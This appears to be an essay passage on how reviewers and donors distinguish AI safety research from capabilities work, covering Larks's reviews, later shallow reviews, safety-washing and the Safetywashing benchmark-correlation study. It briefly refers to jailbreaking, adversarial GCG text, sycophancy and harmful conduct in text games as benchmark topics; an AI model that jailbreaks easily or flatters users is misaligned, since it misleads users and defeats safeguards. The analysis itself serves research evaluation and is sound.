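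Whether InstructGPT counts as safety work depends on what the reviewer measures. Hendrycks and Mazeika criticized training language models on user preferences across general tasks, because users prefer smarter models. *Pragmatic AI Safety* counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so by that standard much of InstructGPT's improvement was a capabilities externality. But its scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this drop an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it. A reviewer who judged capabilities only by those tests would clearly pass InstructGPT, because it became more truthful and less toxic with only a small loss in capability.

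Benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a model can do, while user preferences are probably the better guide to how much money it will attract. RLHF mostly affected which models users preferred. Christiano made a similar distinction when he argued that RLHF increases risk only indirectly, by making AI more useful.

Larks's rules allow a more favourable verdict on RLHF than Hendrycks and Mazeika's. All three mark down safety work that enhances capabilities, but Larks also gave credit for steering other developers towards safer approaches. RLHF arguably had that effect by making human judgement a normal part of training. In 2017 Larks was encouraged that Christiano's ideas were beginning to fit with mainstream machine learning. Larks also considered replaceability, which would reduce both the credit and the blame for RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss neglected problems when advising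 researchers on what to work on, but their measurements of a method do not depend on whether another laboratory was about to publish it.

### Objections to drawing the line

A method that makes AI do what people want will usually make it more useful. One commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* wrote that "Alignment IS capabilities research". Christiano compared avoiding such work to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. Hendrycks answers that plenty of safety research has no such side effect. *Pragmatic AI Safety* observes that almost no papers on defending models against deliberately misleading inputs have improved ordinary accuracy. It concedes that safety has commercial value, since companies are more willing to release a system they consider safe, but judges this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. Hendrycks's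 answer works well for robustness and anomaly detection, but less well for getting a model to follow its users' intentions, where the safety goal and the product are nearly the same thing.

Some researchers say they need more capable models because the most dangerous behaviour does not appear in weak ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems can be studied now, and that safety researchers can use the stronger models that others will build anyway. Christiano's experience with debate supports them, since the models he needed eventually became available. *Pragmatic AI Safety* accepts that capabilities work might be justified if safety researchers ran out of problems they could study on existing models.

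Replaceability is always partly a guess, as the argument about Schulman shows. A reviewer can still look for earlier papers and independent teams working on the same problem. The reviewer can also check whether the ranking of organisations changes under different assumptions and, if it does, should tell donors that the ranking depends on a guess.

An outside reader also cannot see how people will use a paper later. Larks was reviewing research on simulated robots and Atari games five years before ChatGPT. Alex Flint, who published reflections on Larks's 2020 review, thought it extremely hard to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the understanding of AI safety, even with years of hindsight. His point makes the safety benefit as uncertain as the harm, so it supports using moderate discounts and revisiting old judgements rather than ignoring only the harm. A review limited to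 one year's papers does not naturally revisit old judgements.

Flint also disputed Larks's "research flywheel" model of how the field grows. He worried that prestige would attract people with little interest in the mission, and that the growing volume of papers would make deep work harder. If he is right, reviewers should be slower to reward a paper for getting mainstream researchers interested in safety, and that effect is one of the main points in RLHF's favour. A reader replied that a research field differs from a company because people doing deep work can ignore most of what others publish. Flint still wanted to help anyone who sincerely wished to contribute, but remained sceptical of using incentives to make the field grow.

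If reviewers penalise capabilities work, a laboratory may describe such work as safety research, report only the tests on which its model did not improve, or keep the work secret. Secrecy does some good if the method would have sped up dangerous AI. But if the laboratory publishes the method and leaves out the evidence of capability gains, everyone can use the method and reviewers know less about it. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have researchers report measurements of both safety and capabilities, and they designed a worksheet for authors to analyse how their papers affect existential risk. A reviewer could refuse credit to any paper without both measurements, but that rule would have excluded the 2017 paper that Larks liked a great deal.

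## How did later reviewers and critics of safety-washing handle the problem?

Larks stopped after the 2021 edition, and the yearly overviews that followed had a different purpose. The first "shallow review", published in 2023, was a long index of research agendas, with rough estimates of how many people worked on each and how much funding it had. Gavin, one of its writers, contrasted it with Larks's reviews and said that directing donations was not its main aim, though it did suggest a few places to give.

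### Reviews that list the field

An agenda got into the 2023 index if Gavin had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Gavin did not look for research by ordinary laboratories and academics who did not describe it as alignment. That excludes a lot of generic ML work because of how researchers label it, rather than because someone else would have done it anyway. The rule would also tend to miss projects like the Minecraft assistant, which Larks had credited even though it did not seem to be motivated by alignment.

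A label becomes a weak filter once people benefit from using it. Gavin expected alignment's new fame to attract opportunists, and wrote that the field had already half-abandoned the term "AI safety" because of "motivated semantic creep". But people doing ordinary product work could still meet the index's one criterion by calling that work "alignment".

The index did give donors some of the information they needed to apply their own discount. It listed RLHF and similar methods as an agenda called "prosaic alignment", with about 1,000 people working on it full time and a large fraction of the AI industry's resources behind it. Timaeus, a group studying how structure forms inside a network during training, had ten people and $145,000. Gavin didn't discount RLHF himself, but a donor who cared about replaceability could easily see that another $10,000 would matter less to prosaic alignment than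 to Timaeus.

For the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the compilers also searched conferences and preprints for work from outside the usual forums. They included whatever seemed relevant to them, a criterion they called "vibes", and declined to comment on quality. They did introduce the section on testing how models behave with the note "Arguably not itself safety work but a useful input", but they did not exclude any paper because of this doubt about the whole category.

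The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. It excluded "general capabilities evals", meaning tests of what models can do in general, but included 34 items under "Capability evals" and five more under "AGI metrics", which are measures of progress towards human-level generality. A benchmark like Ought's RAFT could plausibly be either included or excluded under this distinction.

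The compilers kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links and spent about two hours on each entry. A commenter from one of the listed groups reported that its three papers appeared under invented titles and that a critique listed beside them did not seem to exist. In two hours per entry, compilers can report that a project exists but can hardly judge what it changed.

Judging work by intent is also more lenient than Larks's test, which depended on effects. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences was sincerely motivated by safety, so it would pass no matter how much it later contributed to ChatGPT.

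### Counting papers and grading companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked only at companies. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They usually judged a paper's relevance to safety from its title and abstract. They noted that no clear boundary separates safety from capabilities research, and counted papers in the grey area in full.

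The largest category, with 31 papers, was better ways of training models on human feedback. Interpretability (working out what a network is computing) came next with 19. A count of safety papers can depend heavily on how a reviewer treats one disputed topic. If a reviewer gave no credit for the human feedback papers, the total would fall from 80 to 49, and interpretability's share would rise from 24% to 39%. Excluding the whole category would be too harsh, because it includes debate and other methods for supervising AI systems that people cannot easily check.

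Delaney and colleagues mentioned that research can do harm but left that question out of their scope. They paid much more attention to replaceability, considering for each topic, rather than each paper, whether companies would pursue it anyway to protect their reputations, comply with regulation or make their products more useful. They concluded that three topics might progress slowly without outside money: deliberately building small examples of misaligned models, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. A donor can use this advice without guessing what another laboratory was about to publish.

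Their count has a bias that they partly acknowledged. A company may keep a safety method private if the method also makes models more capable, because publishing it would help competitors. Published papers may therefore understate the share of companies' safety research that also advances capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of counting papers. A panel of seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the existential safety area, where the best grade was D+. Capabilities research has no indicator of its own. The panelists chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot calculate how much a company's papers affected its result.

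The Future of Life Institute hopes the index will help the public tell "genuine safety measures from empty commitments". Four of the nine indicators for current harms are results on safety benchmarks. These results can serve that purpose only if a high score reflects something a company did for safety, and not just that it built a stronger model.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

In the 2021 review, Larks relayed a speculation that talk of near-term issues might work as a kind of "greenwashing". A company challenged about extinction could reply that it takes AI ethics very seriously and is therefore working on privacy. Larks thought this reply would be rhetorically powerful. The worry was that it would change the subject, and had little to do with the quality of the privacy work.

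A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum warned more broadly about safety-washing, which it defined as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company makes safety a high priority. It compared the practice to a hotel asking guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. An AI company might choose whichever approach to safety suits its business, or publicise a safety team that has little power.

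The post listed four harms of safety-washing. People become confused about what matters, and words lose their meaning. Some people take jobs at harmful companies or give them money, believing that they are helping. The public feels safer than it is and prepares less. A company that already has a good reputation has less reason to earn it. The second harm is the most direct for donors, because it is the mistake that Larks's reviews were supposed to prevent.

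A commenter objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so accusations of safety-washing could be used against people who simply disagree. For example, a researcher might think the case for extinction risk is flimsy, work on preventing faulty medical diagnoses instead, and sincerely call that AI safety. The poster accepted the point, and both liked the more specific term "existential safety".

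Safety-washing also differs from the faults that Larks discounted because it requires a misleading claim. The Codex paper made no such claim, and Larks still criticised it. A paper can describe its contribution to safety accurately and still be replaceable. Exposing misleading claims would therefore identify only some of the papers a donor might want to discount.

### Testing the benchmarks

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to settle such disputes by measurement. The idea came from Hendrycks, who had already argued that safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities. The team used "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves other things, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

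They first tabulated 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

Next they used principal component analysis to reduce each row to a single number. This technique finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, its capabilities score is *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. This score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, because a model that did well on one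 benchmark usually did well on the others.

Finally, they tested the models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capabilities scores. Spearman correlation compares only how the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

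| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; researchers use it to study how to supervise stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
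| GCG | Resists computer-generated text designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. Of their 22 main results for chat models, ten were above 40%, three were between zero and 40%, and nine were negative.

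Benchmarks for the same safety problem could differ in how their scores correlated with capability. Older tests of whether a model copes with deliberately misleading text had correlations of up to 81.5%, while all three tests of jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) had negative ones. In ethics, scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability, unlike scores on tests of how a model behaves. A reviewer therefore cannot discount or approve a whole topic, such as robustness, by its name alone.

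A strongly negative correlation with capability also needs careful interpretation. Models score well on WMDP by getting questions about dangerous subjects wrong, so a weak model looks safe because it knows little. WMDP scores correlate with capability about as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively. A laboratory therefore can't use WMDP to present a bigger model as a safer one, which was the team's concern, but a good score could still reflect a weak model.

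Ren and colleagues suggested several reasons why capabilities work gets called safety research. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. Another reason is "safety by association", in which people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be about safety. Reviewers who go organisation by organisation are especially likely to make this mistake. Larks's labels on the papers from OpenAI and Ought helped a little to prevent it.

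### How stable are the correlations?

These results are for models from 2024. When Larks reviewed TruthfulQA in 2021, more advanced models gave more false answers because they were better at imitating human misconceptions. Three years later, more capable chat models were clearly more truthful on the same test. A reviewer who used the early results to predict whether truthfulness would improve by itself would have wrongly expected it to get worse.

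Newer work shows how much the results depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit from July 2026, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment score across 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 across 19 newer models and −0.16 across all 40. The change might be partly due to chance, since the uncertainty range for the combined figure included −0.45.

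This problem is general because the samples are small. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 60%. The actual models are not independent, because many come from the same few families.

A low correlation may also mean only that a benchmark doesn't measure much. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models scored for jailbreaking refused every request. A test that gives half the models the same perfect score cannot rank them, so it cannot show whether stronger models are safer. Ren and colleagues likewise cautioned in 2024 that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

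*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that those that claim to measure the same capability ranked models consistently, but those that claim to measure the same safety property did not. The researchers did not conclude that the safety benchmarks were badly made, since a property such as fairness may have several unrelated parts. Either way, the result is a problem for reviewers, because a method that does well on one test of a safety property might do nothing on another.

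### Why a correlation does not settle what a paper did

Ren and colleagues compared different models at one time, but a reviewer wants to know what changed because of a particular paper. The study's results on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how different these questions can be.

Across chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had only 20.1%. The Brier score's correlation is higher because it combines calibration error with a term that depends only on accuracy. If a model is right a fraction *p* of the time and always states the same confidence *c*, its Brier score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The first term is the squared calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

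Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but its stated confidence is 80%. Its score is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. A researcher then corrects its stated confidence to 60%, which lowers the score to 0.24. The model is no more capable, but people can now trust its stated confidence. A second model that is right 90% of the time, with a stated confidence of 100%, scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This is much better than the corrected model's score, even though the second model is overconfident.

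A reviewer who dismissed the researcher's paper because Brier scores track capability would discount a pure safety improvement. Ren and colleagues accepted that the Brier score can isolate calibration when people compare methods on a single model. But they objected to relying on this, because researchers gradually stop making such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on robustness to corrupted images, for instance, early measures controlled for capability and later work dropped them. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a reviewer of an individual paper can check whether it compares methods on the same model.

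A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a paper's contribution to capabilities. Resistance to GCG attacks does not rise with capability, so a paper that improves it looks like real safety work. But if the improvement comes from a new training method that also makes models better at mathematics, the paper has a capabilities externality that the benchmark's correlation with capabilities cannot show.

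The correlations are more useful for judging replaceability. Ren and colleagues argued that safety researchers should skip safety properties that improve as models get stronger and work on problems that will persist. Their argument closely resembles Larks's rule about by-products of capabilities research.

Even here the evidence is indirect, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work on them. Their models would then score well on both capability and safety, but the safety scores would stop rising if the safety work stopped. Ren and colleagues did find strong correlations in 27 base models, including 69.7% for TruthfulQA. Base models have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that training cannot explain all of the correlation. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that correlations among models from the same organisation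 averaged near zero, and that equally capable models from different organisations differed in safety. On those tests, safety seems to depend partly on what a company does besides making its models more capable.

Much of the work Larks reviewed has no benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out research on making models transparent and on detecting anomalies because neither had well-established tests. Benchmarks also can't be used to score MIRI's mathematics or Cotra's essay, so a reviewer still has to read and judge them.
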